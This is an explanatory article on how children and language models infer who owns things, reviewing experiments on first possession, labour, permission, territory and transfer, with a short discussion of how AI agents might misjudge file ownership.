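# Ownership inference in children and in language models

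## What ownership is and why it has to be inferred

Ownership inference means working out who owns a thing from indirect evidence, such as who had it first or who decides how it is used. Developmental psychologists study it mainly in young children, who have to do it long before they could understand property law. More recently, researchers have asked similar questions of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

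Ana buys a bicycle and lends it to Ben for the summer. Ben goes away in July and, with Ana's agreement, lends it to Cara, who rides it to work. A neighbour who sees Cara unlock it every morning would probably think it was hers. Cara has possession of the bicycle, meaning that she physically holds and uses it at the moment. Ana has ownership, a socially recognised relation that gives her rights over the bicycle whoever is holding it. Ben has neither, although he lent it to Cara. If a thief takes the bicycle from Cara, the thief has possession of it, but Ana still owns it.

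In common-law countries, possession still gives a person a right to an object that holds against everyone except people with a better claim, so Cara can demand the bicycle back from the thief but cannot refuse it to Ana.

By August, Cara may also have come to feel that the bicycle is hers. In *Ownership*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Friedman (2025) distinguishes this feeling, psychological ownership, from legal ownership, which other people recognise. In his example, someone who sits at the same library table every day may come to think of it as their spot, but if they told a stranger to move, the other readers would be unlikely to take their side. "Legal" is a slightly misleading word, since people can recognise a child's claim to a marble without involving the law. A person can also own something without feeling that it is theirs, such as an inheritance they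 have not yet heard of. Whether a language model could feel that anything is its own is a separate question, and a model does not need that feeling to answer correctly that the bicycle is Ana's.

### What an owner may do

Most accounts give an owner three main rights. The right of use lets Ana ride the bicycle. The right of exclusion lets her decide whether anyone else can ride it. The right of transfer lets her give it away or sell it. Smith-Flores, Doerksen and colleagues similarly observe in *Children consider costs to owners when reasoning about ownership transgressions* that looking inside a backpack, decorating it or donating it seems objectionable unless the backpack is yours.

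The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004), which the legal philosophers Jeremy Waldron and James Penner revised in January 2026, makes slightly finer distinctions than this list. On their account, the owner has a liberty to use the thing and a right to exclusive possession, which gives everyone else a duty to keep off. The owner also has the power to license what would otherwise be a trespass and the power to transfer the whole title. The power to license makes borrowing possible. Ana used it when she told Ben he could have the bicycle for the summer, and Cara may ride the bicycle only because Ana's permission extended to her. These rights and powers don't amount to absolute control. The owner of a historic building may run it as a shop or a hotel and still have no right to knock it down, so "sole and despotic dominion", the eighteenth-century jurist William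 Blackstone's definition of property, which Waldron and Penner (2026) quote in *Notes to Property and Ownership*, is too strong.

Theorists disagree about how these pieces are related. On the "bundle of rights" view, associated with the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, ownership is a name for a collection of rights that varies from case to case. The owner of a car and the owner of a patent have different collections, and some jurists have proposed dropping the word "ownership" from technical legal language. Opponents answer that a single right is central to ownership. Thomas Merrill takes it to be the right to exclude others, while Larissa Katz takes it to be the owner's exclusive authority to decide how a thing is used. Both the bundle view and Katz's can explain why Ana still owns the bicycle after giving up its use for the summer. A bundle theorist can say that she has lent out one right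 from the collection, and Katz can say that lending the bicycle is one more decision about what happens to it.

Children's answers bear on this dispute, though less decisively than they first seem to. In *Ownership Rights*, Nancekivell, Millar and colleagues describe an experiment in which preschoolers saw a person with an object and listed all the ways that person could use it. Each child heard that the object belonged to the person, to somebody else or to no one. Children listed many uses when the object was the person's own or ownerless, but few when it was somebody else's, and they often added without prompting that using other people's things is not allowed. The chapter concludes that children may think of ownership mainly as a restriction on non-owners, perhaps even as a single right, with no separate right of use. But if use is a liberty, as Waldron and Penner hold, anybody is free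 to use a thing that no one owns, so we would expect children to list as many uses for the ownerless object as for the person's own. The experiment does establish that exclusion is prominent in how preschoolers think about ownership.

### Why nobody can simply look

Nothing about the bicycle shows that it is Ana's. Nancekivell, Van de Vondervoort and Friedman point out in *Young Children's Understanding of Ownership* that examining a seashell will not reveal whether it has an owner, or what that owner may do with it. *Exploring the first possessor bias in children* calls the links between people and property "invisible and abstract". The most visible clue is possession, which is fairly reliable because people mostly carry and use their own things, but it is still often wrong. Blake, Ganea and Harris (2012) give an example in *Possession is not always the law*, in which Billy is playing with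 a ball that belongs to Sally.

Working out who owns something sometimes requires inferring what another person had in mind. Blazsek and Heintz (2025), in *Is Mind-Reading Involved in Ownership Judgments?*, gave 307 adults one of three short stories in which someone takes an inexpensive item. In one story, a man on a train picks up a newspaper that another passenger had been reading. He takes it in both versions, but half the readers learned that the passenger had got off and left the paper on the seat, and the other half that he had only got up and left it with his other belongings. Across all three stories, 70% of readers named the taker as the new owner when the details suggested that the other person had finished with the item, against 38% when they suggested the opposite. These percentages are rough, because one story concerns a book that a shopper puts either back on the shelf or into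 a basket, and it is hard to say that any customer owns it yet. The direction of the difference is still clear enough, and it means that an observer who records only who took what will often get the owner wrong.

So people fall back on cues, and four of them have attracted most of the research:

- **First possession.** The first person known to have had a thing is its owner, an inference that Friedman and Neary (2008), in *Determining who owns what*, traced in preschoolers.
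- **Labour.** Making a thing, or transforming it into something new, gives the maker a claim to it.
- **Transfer.** A gift or a sale changes the owner, whereas a loan or a theft changes only who has the thing, a distinction that Blake and Harris (2009) tested in young children.
- **Control of permission.** Whoever decides if others may use a thing is probably its owner.

A quicker way to learn who owns an object is to be told. A sentence like "That's Sally's ball" can override what a child sees.

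The cues do not always agree. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a set of disputes around cases where they conflict. In one, a person weaves a rabbit out of grass that belongs to someone else. The supplier of the grass has a claim based on prior ownership, and the weaver has one based on labour. Both are claimants, people with some ground for saying that the rabbit is theirs, and examining the rabbit more closely will not decide between them.

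### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values (billions in large models). It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The values are random at first. A training program feeds the network a passage and adjusts the values slightly to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The higher *p* is, the smaller −log *p* is. The program repeats this across an enormous body of text.

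Although no step in the procedure deals with property as such, predicting the next word can depend on who owns what. Suppose a story has Ana lending Ben a bicycle on its first page, and on its tenth page the words "he had finished with the bicycle, so he returned it to". A network can give "Ana" a high probability if it has kept track of the loan; otherwise its prediction will be a guess among the characters. Wills, rental agreements and family quarrels over inheritances pose the same sort of problem. It is reasonable to expect a network trained on a great deal of such writing to pick up a good part of how people talk about ownership, but only tests can show how far it does.

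After a model's main training, developers refine it for specific tasks, a stage that heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* calls "post-training". They typically reward answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. A model's answer about who owns the woven rabbit could therefore come from what people have written about makers and materials, or from a general tendency to sound fair to both sides that raters happened to like, and the answer alone does not show which.

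On its own, a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software treats some of that text as commands. For instance, when a user asks for more space on a shared drive, the model writes a command to list the files. The surrounding program runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another command, perhaps one that deletes something, and this repeats until the task is done. If the model is wrong about who owns a file, it can delete someone else's work, whereas the same mistake in a chat would only produce a wrong sentence.

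On a computer, the counterpart of seeing Cara on the bicycle is seeing that an agent has access to a file. An agent running under one employee's login may be able to open and delete files that a colleague wrote, and a successful command is no better evidence of ownership than Cara having the key to the lock. Before an agent shares or disposes of something, it must, as Xiao and colleagues put it, determine whose permission it needs. Its evidence is mostly text, such as a name in a file's history or a message in which someone hands a project over.

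### Attribution, rights and conduct

Suppose the agent finds one of Ana's spreadsheets on that shared drive. It might name the wrong owner. It might correctly name Ana but misunderstand what her ownership implies, for example by assuming that anyone with access may tidy the file away. Or it might answer every question about Ana and her rights correctly and still delete the spreadsheet. These failures correspond to three questions: whether a system attributes ownership as people do, whether it knows what follows from ownership, and whether it respects ownership when it acts. A good result on one of them is weak evidence about the others.

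People can identify an owner without understanding the owner's rights. Nancekivell and colleagues imagine a man who accepts that the shovel in the next garden is his neighbour's but still thinks he may take it and sell it. Young children show a milder version of this. According to *The role of age, theory of mind, and linguistic ability*, children who acknowledge that a thing has changed owner often fail to attribute the rights to the new owner.

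A more recent result points the other way. In *Data ownership judgments in childhood*, Nancekivell, Vanstone and Nishikiori (2026) told children about Sally, who tells a computer game some facts about herself, such as the street she lives on, and some general facts, such as that houses have kitchens. They asked 90 children whom each piece of information belonged to, and another 128 who should be in charge of it. In both groups, children picked Sally clearly more often for the personal facts than for the general ones only from about the age of eight. Children therefore seem to start judging who owns information and who should control it at about the same age, as one would expect if they have a single connected idea of ownership. But each child answered only one of the two questions, so the study cannot show that any individual child connected owning the information with controlling it.

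Thieves generally know whose things they are taking, so conduct has to be tested separately from judgements about ownership. This matters for language models because the most direct comparison with people so far tests only answers. Xiao and colleagues had 108 participants recruited in China and 24 model configurations divide 100 points among the claimants in each dispute. They note that no one has yet tested whether such judgements guide a model's behaviour in realistic settings. Disputes like the woven rabbit also have no established correct answer. Saying that a model judges "as people do" can only mean that its answers are close to those of a particular group of people, and the people in this study disagreed among themselves.

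### Two meanings of "represent"

Researchers often speak of a child or a model as representing ownership. They can mean that the child or model gives the right answers about who owns what, or that it keeps an internal record of who owns what and uses that record to answer. Blake and Harris (2011), in *Early representations of ownership*, make the second kind of claim, proposing that a child stores ownership as an attribute of the mental record of an object. Blake and colleagues add that the record may take more than one form. A child who sees Billy with a ball may form only a loose association between the boy and the ball, while a child who hears "That's Sally's ball" may store this directly as a fact about the ball.

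A child or a model can answer questions about ownership correctly without keeping a record of who owns what. A program that looked for the phrase "That's Sally's ball" and copied out the name would pass a simple quiz, but it would fail once a story said in different words that Sally had given the ball away. Wrong answers do not rule out a record either, since a model could keep track of the owner internally and still give a compromise answer when asked. Questions with known or comparable answers are therefore enough to test whether the answers are right, but not whether there is a record behind them. Psychologists have to test for a record in children indirectly, for instance by giving a child new information about an owner and seeing whether the answer changes. When a language model's internal values are open to inspection, researchers can look for the record directly. They can check whether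 the owner's identity can be read from those values while the model processes a story, then alter the values to see whether the answer changes.

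## Experiments on first possession and control

To study how young children infer who owns something, psychologists usually tell them a very short story. A boy plays with a ball, and then a girl plays with it. The experimenter asks whose ball it is, and the child names one of the two. The story omits any fact that would settle the question, such as who bought the ball, so children with no opinion should pick the boy and the girl about equally often. A consistent preference must come from the order of events or from something else in the scene that the experimenter failed to balance.

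In the experiments in *Determining who owns what*, three- and four-year-olds tended to choose the character who had the toy first as its owner, even though the other character had it more recently. Two-year-olds did the same, but only if the toy lay between the two characters when the children were asked. Probably, a toy lying next to someone looks like that person's toy, and for two-year-olds this impression outweighs who had it first.

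These answers are the main evidence for the first possession rule. The child doesn't know who had the ball before the story began, so the boy is only the earliest possessor the child knows of.

Another possible explanation is that people name the character they first connected with the toy, without thinking about ownership. The third of the five experiments ruled this out for preschoolers. Adults read cartoons in which two children took turns with a toy, and judged either who owned it or who liked it more. They chose the first child as the owner, but not as the one who liked it more. If they had only been naming the first child they saw with the toy, they would have chosen that child in both cases.

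Three- and four-year-olds also had difficulty dropping the rule when they had evidence that the first possessor was not the owner, though they managed it in some situations, such as when the toy was a wrapped birthday present. *How two-year-olds work out who owns what* (2008), a summary of this research, reports two guesses by the psychologists about where the rule comes from. Children might pick it up from remarks like "It's her doll, she had it first", or they might be born with a mental system for reasoning about ownership. The story experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, since three-year-olds have already heard plenty of such remarks.

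### Chasing a fox and catching it

Lawyers argued about first possession long before psychologists studied it. In *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 New York case, Lodowick Post was hunting a fox when Jesse Pierson killed and took it. The court ruled for Pierson because he was the first to take possession of the fox. It held, in a passage quoted in *Down the foxhole*, that "mere pursuit gave Post no legal right to the fox".

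Open Casebook's *Allocation* states the general common-law principle that a thing nobody owns goes to the first person to possess it. It adds that reasonable people may differ over what "possession" is and what it means to be "first". In the fox case, for example, the judgment allows that a hunter who mortally wounds an animal and keeps chasing it may already possess it before touching it.

Adults mostly agree with the court. Blake and colleagues recount that, in stories about hunting and fishing, adults favoured the person who captured the animal over the person who had spotted and pursued it. This finding also helps in interpreting the toy stories. If people sided with whoever first took an interest in a thing, they would have favoured the pursuer.

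Friedman (2010), in *Necessary for Possession*, proposed instead that people judge ownership by asking who was probably necessary for the object to come into anyone's possession. Suppose Post had chased the fox to exhaustion and Pierson, walking by, had picked it up. Pierson would still be the first to possess it, but on the necessity account Post has a good claim, perhaps the better one, because Pierson could not have picked up the fox without him. Merely comparing a hunter who has no catch with one who has a fox cannot show whether people are relying on first possession or necessity.

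Friedman and Neary note in *First Possession Beyond the Law* that earlier possessors rank above later ones under property law, and that adults and young children judge ownership the same way. They explain this close agreement between law and intuition by proposing that the first possession rule guides people's reasoning about ownership. Adults could have absorbed the principle from law and custom, so preschoolers' judgments are more informative.

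Pierson became the fox's owner by catching it, because nobody owned it before. But playing with a ball, however early, does not make a boy its owner and is at most a sign that the ball was already his.

### A rule, or a guess about the past

In *First possession, history, and young children's ownership judgments*, Friedman, van de Vondervoort and colleagues (2013) challenged the idea that children apply a first possession rule, going straight from "he had it first" to "it's his". On their object-history account, children try to reconstruct what happened before the story began, and first possession is a useful clue only when it carries information about that past. If a boy has a ball when the story opens, he probably brought it with him, and he probably got it in one of the usual ways. A girl's later turn with the ball reveals much less about where it came from.

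Both accounts predict the same answer in the ordinary two-character story. Their predictions differ when one character has the object first but this reveals nothing about its past, for example because the child already knows where the ball was before either character touched it. A child who applies the rule directly should still choose the first possessor, while a child who is reconstructing the past no longer has a reason to. In the first experiment, 85 children aged three to five relied on first possession only when it was informative about the past, as the history account predicts.

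In the second experiment, 32 five-year-olds heard about one character's past contact with an object and another character's future contact with it. They based their ownership judgments on the past contact. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment provides, because the character with past contact was also the first to have contact, so children applying the first possession rule could give the same answer.

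Other findings fit the history account. Nancekivell and colleagues point out in their 2013 review that from about age three, children expect human-made objects to have owners more often than natural ones. That would make sense if children are thinking about where things come from, since a chair, unlike a pinecone, must have been made by someone. But three- and four-year-olds had difficulty giving up the first possessor when they had evidence against him, which counts against the account. A child who treats first possession as a clue should drop it when given better information. Perhaps the evidence in that experiment was too hard for them to use, but a habit of naming the first possessor would explain the result more simply.

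### Things that nobody owned before

Li, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Chinese preschoolers' ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic*, tested how children assign ownership when there is no earlier owner to infer. They studied 120 children aged three to six at a kindergarten in Kunming, in south-west China. In one story, two toy figures went to the seaside, where one of them found a shell and both wanted it. Each child said who should be given the shell and who could take it home, and then put it near one of the figures. A second story did the same with a piece of wood in a forest. Children at every age favoured the finder.

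So first possession matters to three-year-olds even when it cannot be a sign of earlier ownership. This suggests that children treat first possession both as evidence that someone already owned a thing and as a way of coming to own a thing that nobody owned. The result therefore does not refute the history account of the ball stories. In their review, Nancekivell and colleagues also distinguish judging who owns a thing from knowing how people come to own things. When asked why a boy owns a rock, four- and five-year-olds often say that he found it.

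As worded, though, the shell questions may not measure beliefs about ownership. "Who should the shell be given to?" is about what ought to happen, so a child who thinks finders deserve a reward could choose the finder without any view about whose shell it is.

Li and colleagues also had to explain why an earlier study with a very similar design got a different result. That study compared children in China, the United States, Brazil and Vanuatu. One character found a toy under a tree and another wanted it, and neither three-year-olds nor five-year-olds based their judgments on who found it first. Li and colleagues suggest that a toy under a tree looks like something another child has lost, so neither character has much of a claim to it. This explanation is plausible, and it involves the kind of historical reasoning that Friedman and colleagues describe. However, nobody tested it directly,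 because Li and colleagues used only natural objects.

They then gave the other figure a claim of her own by having her take the shell and turn it into a whistle (in the forest story, the wood became a falcon). Both figures again wanted the result. Three-year-olds still favoured the finder, four-year-olds as a group chose no differently from chance, and five- and six-year-olds favoured the maker.

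The first version of this test had some weaknesses. The experimenter always asked about the plain shell before the whistle. Just before asking who should have the shell, she also checked that the child remembered who had discovered it, which could have sounded like a hint. In a second study with 283 other children, Li and colleagues varied the order and left the memory questions to the end. They also added a comparison group, in which the other figure only played with the shell. The pattern for labour was the same as before. Playing with the shell did not persuade children of any age that the figure should have it, so the older ones were not simply siding with the last character to do something to it. But children were not told whether the maker had permission to take the shell, and those who imagined that she had may have judged her more favourably.

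### Who gives permission

Children can infer ownership from who controls permission to use an object, even if that person has no contact with it. When one character in a story granted or refused another permission to use an object, four- and five-year-olds judged that the character who decided was the owner, but three-year-olds did not. A second experiment focused on three-year-olds and featured a character who prevented someone from using an object. Older three-year-olds took that character to be the owner if the character did so by refusing permission, but not if the character did so in another way. Younger three-year-olds performed at chance.

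The comparison in the second experiment matters because a child who sits on a swing keeps everyone else off it as effectively as an owner could. By about three and a half, children seem to distinguish that kind of control from the authority to decide who may use something, which belongs to ownership. Nancekivell and colleagues give two possible reasons. Children may have noticed that people who give permission usually own the thing, or they may understand that owners are entitled to decide and infer from this who the owner is. The swing comparison fits both explanations, because children who learn from observation could have learned specifically about refusals.

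Either way, the cue can mislead. A neighbour who overheard Ben telling Cara she could ride the bicycle would think Ben owned it, although he was only passing on Ana's permission.

### Whose land it is on

All these cues require seeing somebody do something, but most of the things a child comes across are just lying around. Goulding and Friedman (2018), in *The Development of Territory-Based Inferences of Ownership*, tested whether children infer who owns such objects from whose land they are on. In six experiments with 504 children, they showed pictures of two houses, one belonging to a man called Ben, and asked about objects on the two lawns.

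Three-year-olds said that objects on Ben's own lawn were his 91% of the time, and that objects on his neighbour's lawn were his 35% of the time. But Ben was standing on his own side of the road, so the children might have been judging by how near he was. Goulding and Friedman therefore told another group that Ben was visiting his neighbour. These children still said the objects on his own lawn were his 92% of the time. They said the objects on the neighbour's lawn were his 55% of the time, which is at chance but higher than in the first group. The groups were small (28 children each), but Ben's nearness to the objects seems to have had some effect, though not enough to cancel the effect of whose land they were on.

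Children said Ben owned objects on his land even when he had done nothing to acquire them or didn't know about them. In one experiment, seeds blew onto his lawn and the one next door while he was away, and grew into flowers and ugly plants. Children were more likely to say that Ben owned the plants on his lawn than those next door, but the lawn did not affect their answers about which plants he liked. In another experiment, four- and five-year-olds mostly agreed that Ben owned a diamond or a gold nugget that he didn't know was under his lawn, although they were more likely to say he owned the things he did know about.

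Territory can conflict with first possession, as when somebody finds a valuable object on another person's land. Early Roman law gave such treasure to the landowner, and according to Goulding and Friedman, adults today typically side with the landowner too, unless the place is public, like a shop. Territory can settle who owns an object only if the land itself has an owner. Verkuyten, Sierksma and Thijs (2014), in *First arrival and owning the land*, found that children aged nine to twelve infer that a place belongs to whoever arrived there first.

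In the most revealing experiments, a dog moved things around the two yards and sometimes carried a ball from one lawn to the other. Four- and five-year-olds tended to judge ownership by the lawn the ball came from, but three-year-olds did not. Because three-year-olds tend to answer yes to yes-or-no questions, Goulding and Friedman repeated the test with a second person in front of the other house and asked "Whose ball is it?" Four-year-olds chose the owner of the original lawn 76% of the time and five-year-olds 91%, while three-year-olds chose the owner of the lawn where the ball ended up 60% of the time. In a further experiment, the dog brought objects from "far away", and five-year-olds mostly denied that these were Ben's, as if they had inferred that the objects already belonged to someone.

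This is a problem for the object-history account. If three-year-olds pick the first possessor because they are reasoning about a toy's past, they should also succeed in the dog task, where they have just watched the relevant events. The results may differ because of where the object is when children are asked the question. Two-year-olds in the original toy stories preferred the first possessor only when the toy lay between the characters, whereas in the dog task the ball is on the wrong lawn. Perhaps three-year-olds can use an object's history, but not when its current position strongly suggests a different owner. No experiment has yet tested this, for example by having the dog drop the ball in the middle of the road.

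### Animals and people

Being on someone's land is a weaker sign of ownership for things that can leave it, such as animals. Cognition Today's *Kids reason that Caged Animals are Owned but Free ones aren't* describes three experiments in which Julia Espinosa and Christina Starmans asked children aged five to eight about animals in somebody's backyard. In the first, which used familiar wild animals such as foxes and owls, 94 children were much more likely to say that the person owned a caged animal than a free one. Another 100 children answered similarly about invented animals in an alien's yard, where they could not rely on what they knew about familiar animals.

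Children might still treat a cage as a sign of ownership, because the animals they see in cages at zoos and pet shops all have owners. So in the third experiment, with 81 children, Espinosa and Starmans replaced the cage with a tall fence and told children whether the animal could jump or fly over it. Most children thought the alien owned the animals that could not get out, but far fewer thought it owned those that could. The yard and fence were present in both cases, so the difference must be due to whether the animal could leave.

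If children infer that whoever controls a living thing owns it, they should conclude that their parents own them, and Starmans and Friedman (2023) found in *Why Children Believe They Are Owned* that most do. They asked 104 children aged four to seven whether anybody owns various living things. The children said that somebody owns pets and other domestic animals in 88% of answers, and that nobody owns wild animals in 66%. They said that somebody owns human children in 69% of answers, compared with 35% among adults. When another 62 children were asked about specific pairs of people, they said that a parent owns their child in 86% of answers, but that a teacher owns a pupil in only 28%. Teachers also give orders, so control alone cannot explain these answers unless children think of a teacher's authority as delegated by the parents. In a last experiment, children were less likely to regard a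 child as owned if that child made decisions against parental authority.

Probably no one had taught these children that their parents own them, so their answers are good evidence that they were applying a principle of their own to a new case. However, they may mean something looser by "own" than adults do, even though Starmans and Friedman avoided the word "belong", which can just mean being part of a family.

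### When somebody says whose it is

Adults often trust a spoken claim about ownership over what they see. Blake and colleagues tested when children begin to do the same, with 391 children between two and a half and six. The experimenter acted out stories with a boy doll, a girl doll and a toy. When nothing contradicted a statement like "That's Sally's ball", even the two-year-olds used it to pick the owner more often than chance. To create a conflict, Blake and colleagues then had the boy doll, Billy, play with the ball while the experimenter said it was Sally's. In a variant, Sally said "That's my ball" herself, and Billy only remarked that it was a nice ball.

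For each of two conflict stories, the child said whose ball it was and who could keep it, giving four answers in total. Blake and colleagues sorted children by whether at least three of these answers favoured the person named as owner or at least three favoured the person holding the toy. The table combines results from the 307 children who heard either version.

| Age | Followed the spoken claim | Followed possession | Neither pattern |
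| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 21% | 31% | 48% |
| 3 | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| 4 | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| 5 | 81% | 4% | 15% |

A child who guessed at random on all four questions would have a 31% chance of falling in the "possession" column and the same chance of falling in the "spoken claim" column. Nearly a third of the two-year-olds fit the possession pattern, but that is about what guessing would produce, so their answers give no sign that they systematically sided with the possessor. They seem not to have known how to resolve the conflict between possession and the spoken claim. The five-year-olds' answers were far from random, and they named the stated owner about as reliably when the other doll had the toy as when there was no conflict.

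Children responded the same way whether they heard the claim before or after seeing the toy in use. This rules out the idea that the younger children formed a first impression from possession and could not revise it. Blake and colleagues prefer a social explanation. At home, toddlers hear siblings say "mine" about things that aren't theirs, and mothers do not consistently back the owner when two children quarrel over a toy, so small children have some reason to discount such talk. At preschool they come across labels like "Billy's locker", which are mostly true. If this explanation is right, children who spend more time outside the home should start trusting spoken claims earlier, but the study did not test this.

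A claim from the supposed owner worked no better than one from the narrator. Four-year-olds as a group were at chance when a doll claimed the toy for herself, though only 20 took part in that version. Nobody in these stories disputed the claim, and a child who accepts Sally's word while Billy says nothing might well hesitate if Billy said the ball was his.

### What a choice between two characters can show

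Stories like these can isolate a cue because the experimenter can swap the characters, vary the order and keep everything else the same. A consistent preference for the first possessor or the person who gives permission then shows that the cue alone is enough to influence children's answers. Swapping the characters is essential because three-year-olds already think that a doll is more likely to belong to a girl and car keys to an adult, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Property Values*. A careless pairing of toy and character could therefore produce a preference unrelated to who came first.

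The question "Whose ball is it?" also implies that the ball has an owner and that the owner is one of the two characters. A child who thinks that nobody owns it, or that they share it, cannot say so. Goulding and Friedman mostly asked yes-or-no questions to avoid this, but then had to deal with children who say yes to everything. In one of their experiments, Starmans and Friedman excluded 21 children for answering yes to every warm-up question and kept 62, although including the 21 hardly changed the results. Neither format is reliable alone, so the dog experiments are stronger evidence than most, because four- and five-year-olds based their answers on the original lawn with both formats.

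Group results at chance are particularly hard to interpret, because every child may have been guessing, or half may have firmly held one view and half the other. Counting the children who answered consistently helps, if the count is compared with what guessing would produce. *Who Is the Rightful Owner?*, which used stories about toys changing hands, classed about a third of three- and four-year-olds as having a first possessor bias because they sided with the original possessor in at least nine of twelve answers. About 7% of children would reach that score by guessing (the paper's figure of 5.4% is the chance of exactly nine), so the bias is real, but most children of that age did not show it consistently.

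Even when a clear majority of children choose the same character, their choices do not measure how strong they think that character's claim is. If nine in ten five-year-olds pick the maker of the whistle, each of them may still think the finder's claim is almost as good. The adults and language models in Xiao and colleagues' disputes could show how close the claims seemed by dividing 100 points between the claimants, but this task would be too hard for most four-year-olds.

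In *Exploring the first possessor bias in children*, seven- and eight-year-olds kept favouring the first possessor after property was transferred between other people, but the bias shrank greatly or vanished when the story put the child in the first person. The bias may therefore partly reflect difficulty following transfers between other people rather than a belief about ownership.

A child can also say that the ball is Sally's and then grab it. To avoid this problem, Blake and colleagues suggested letting children see another child playing with an attractive toy, or telling them that another child owns it, and recording whether they leave it alone and whether they protest when somebody else takes it.

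## Experiments on labour and transfer

The girl who turned the shell into a whistle took little from the other girl, who had only just picked up the shell. A maker's claim is harder to defend when the material already has a settled owner. If Ben carves a bird out of Ana's firewood, the labour rule favours Ben, but he can own the bird only if Ana stops owning the wood.

### Borrowed clay

Kanngiesser, Gjersoe and Hood (2010), in *The Effect of Creative Labor on Property-Ownership Transfer by Preschool Children and Adults*, presented three- and four-year-olds and adults with a conflict of this kind. The Association for Psychological Science's *An intuitive sense of property* describes the procedure. The experimenter and the participant each began with a distinct set of clay animals, such as blue ducks for one and red butterflies for the other. Each then borrowed an animal from the other's set.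 The borrower either made it into a new animal with a cookie cutter, only snipped off a bit of clay with a knife, or just held it. The participant then judged who owned the animal.

Both children and adults were more likely to say that the clay now belonged to the borrower if the borrower had made something new from it than if they had snipped or held it. The effect was significantly stronger in the children. Li and Dong (2023) sum up the result in *How you get it matters* by saying that most of the preschoolers accepted that the model belonged to whoever had made it, while many of the adults did not.

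Several simpler explanations do not fit the results. Children did not claim the animals they had only held, as they would have if they had merely wanted more clay. The time a borrower spent on the clay made no difference, so children were not rewarding longer contact. Recutting a duck into a different duck was enough to give the borrower a claim, and turning it into an elephant strengthened that claim only somewhat, so the claim did not depend on the duck no longer existing, which would have left its owner with nothing to own.

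The Association for Psychological Science suggests that adults gave less weight to labour because they have outgrown an intuitive belief in the rights of people who improve things and replaced it with formal law. That may be so, but the clay was borrowed, and perhaps the adults were just more aware that borrowers should return things.

Kanngiesser and Hood (2014), in *Young children's understanding of ownership rights for newly made objects*, found that two- and three-year-olds claimed things they had made themselves but rarely claimed raw material they had only handled. By age four, children also use making to explain ownership. According to the Association for Psychological Science, when asked why a painting belongs to a girl, they suggest that she painted it.

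Results from experiments in which children make objects themselves may not apply to disputes between other people. In Kanngiesser, Itakura and Hood's *The effect of labour on ownership decisions in two cultures*, Japanese preschoolers assigned objects to their creators when they took part in the making, but not when they watched videos of a dispute between a creator and the owner of the material. Japanese adults showed the opposite pattern. Most of the evidence on the limits of the labour rule comes from stories about disputes between strangers.

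### What the material and the work are worth

Labour usually makes a thing more valuable, so people who favour the maker could be responding to the added value. To separate the effects of labour and value, *Not by labor alone* (Kanngiesser and Hood, 2014) asked participants to judge disputes between the owner of a material and an artist who had used it for an artwork. Participants gave the artwork to the artist more often when the material was cheap than when it was expensive (plastic rather than gold, in Li and Dong's account). The size of this effect depended on how much effort the artist had made. In a third experiment, participants sided with the artist more often if the artist's work had raised the value of the material than if it had added no value.

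People seem to have compared what each party stood to lose. An owner who loses a lump of plastic loses little, while an artist who has to hand over a valuable sculpture loses a lot. The owner's loss is much larger if the material is gold. This differs somewhat from the usual labour rule, which counts work even if it doesn't make the material more valuable.

Li and Dong varied value more systematically. They gave 148 Chinese university students 48 short disputes. In one, Zhao Lei gets hold of Li Ming's plastic cup, worth ¥10, and makes it into a sound box worth either ¥10,000 or ¥11. In other versions, Zhao Lei only draws a picture on the cup, and its price again rises enormously or hardly at all. Li Ming then claims the object, and the student chooses between the two men. Li and Dong wrote similar stories about wood and clay.

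The students chose the original owner in about 81% of cases when the value had barely risen and in 74% when it had risen a thousandfold. Giving the object a new function had a similarly small effect, lowering the rate from 80% to 75%. These averages include stories in which Zhao Lei stole the cup, where neither the added value nor the new function made a significant difference.

The two sets of experiments disagree about the effect of the material's value. Kanngiesser and Hood found that expensive material strengthens the owner's claim. Li and Dong ran a second study with gold, rosewood and diamonds, and its 138 students supported the owners slightly less than students in the first study had supported the owners of cups and clay (73% against 78%, a difference just short of significance). The results probably differ because Li and Dong scaled the gain in value to the starting price. Their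 gold went from ¥10,000 to ¥10 million, so the maker had added far more value than anyone could add to a cup. If people weigh the owner's loss against the maker's contribution, raising both at once should leave support for the owner roughly unchanged, which is close to what Li and Dong found.

### How the maker got the material

The same stories varied how Zhao Lei got the cup, and this mattered more than the price. Students favoured Li Ming, the original owner, when Zhao Lei had stolen the cup, borrowed it or simply taken it. When Li Ming had lost the cup and Zhao Lei had found it, they favoured neither man, regardless of whether its value had soared or it had been made into something else. Results were nearly the same for the precious materials, except that students also split about evenly when the maker had taken the material, turned it into something new and made it vastly more valuable.

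"Take" is ambiguous, since friends often take each other's things without stealing them. Li and Dong worried that students who had also read about thefts might have read "took" as "stole", so they gave 96 new students only the stories about taking. These students still favoured the owner in every version.

Li and Dong suggest two reasons why finding is different, but they tested neither. A finder may not know that the cup has an owner, and people may partly blame the owner for losing it. Li and Dong also describe an earlier study in which Chinese adults preferred the finder, who had made furniture out of lost wood. The finder in that story needed the furniture for a marriage, so sympathy may have influenced the adults' judgments.

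Children start to distinguish between borrowed and taken material at about four. Li, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Transfer Types on Labor's Role in Ownership Judgments*, told Chinese three- to five-year-olds and adults about a person who took or borrowed someone else's object and then modified it. Four- and five-year-olds tended to name the person who modified the object as its owner if that person had taken it. They were less inclined to do so if the object had been borrowed, but still did not side with the original owner. Adults sided with the original owner in both cases, and three-year-olds favoured neither party.

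Borrowing weakens the maker's claim more than taking does, even though it involves permission, perhaps because a borrower has agreed to return the thing, while "took" leaves open what the two people had agreed. This may also explain an older result by Hook, which Li and colleagues recount. A boy borrows a block of wood from another boy and carves it into an eagle. Ten-year-olds, fifteen-year-olds and adults all denied that the carving made it his. Li and Dong add that he had no permission to carve it.

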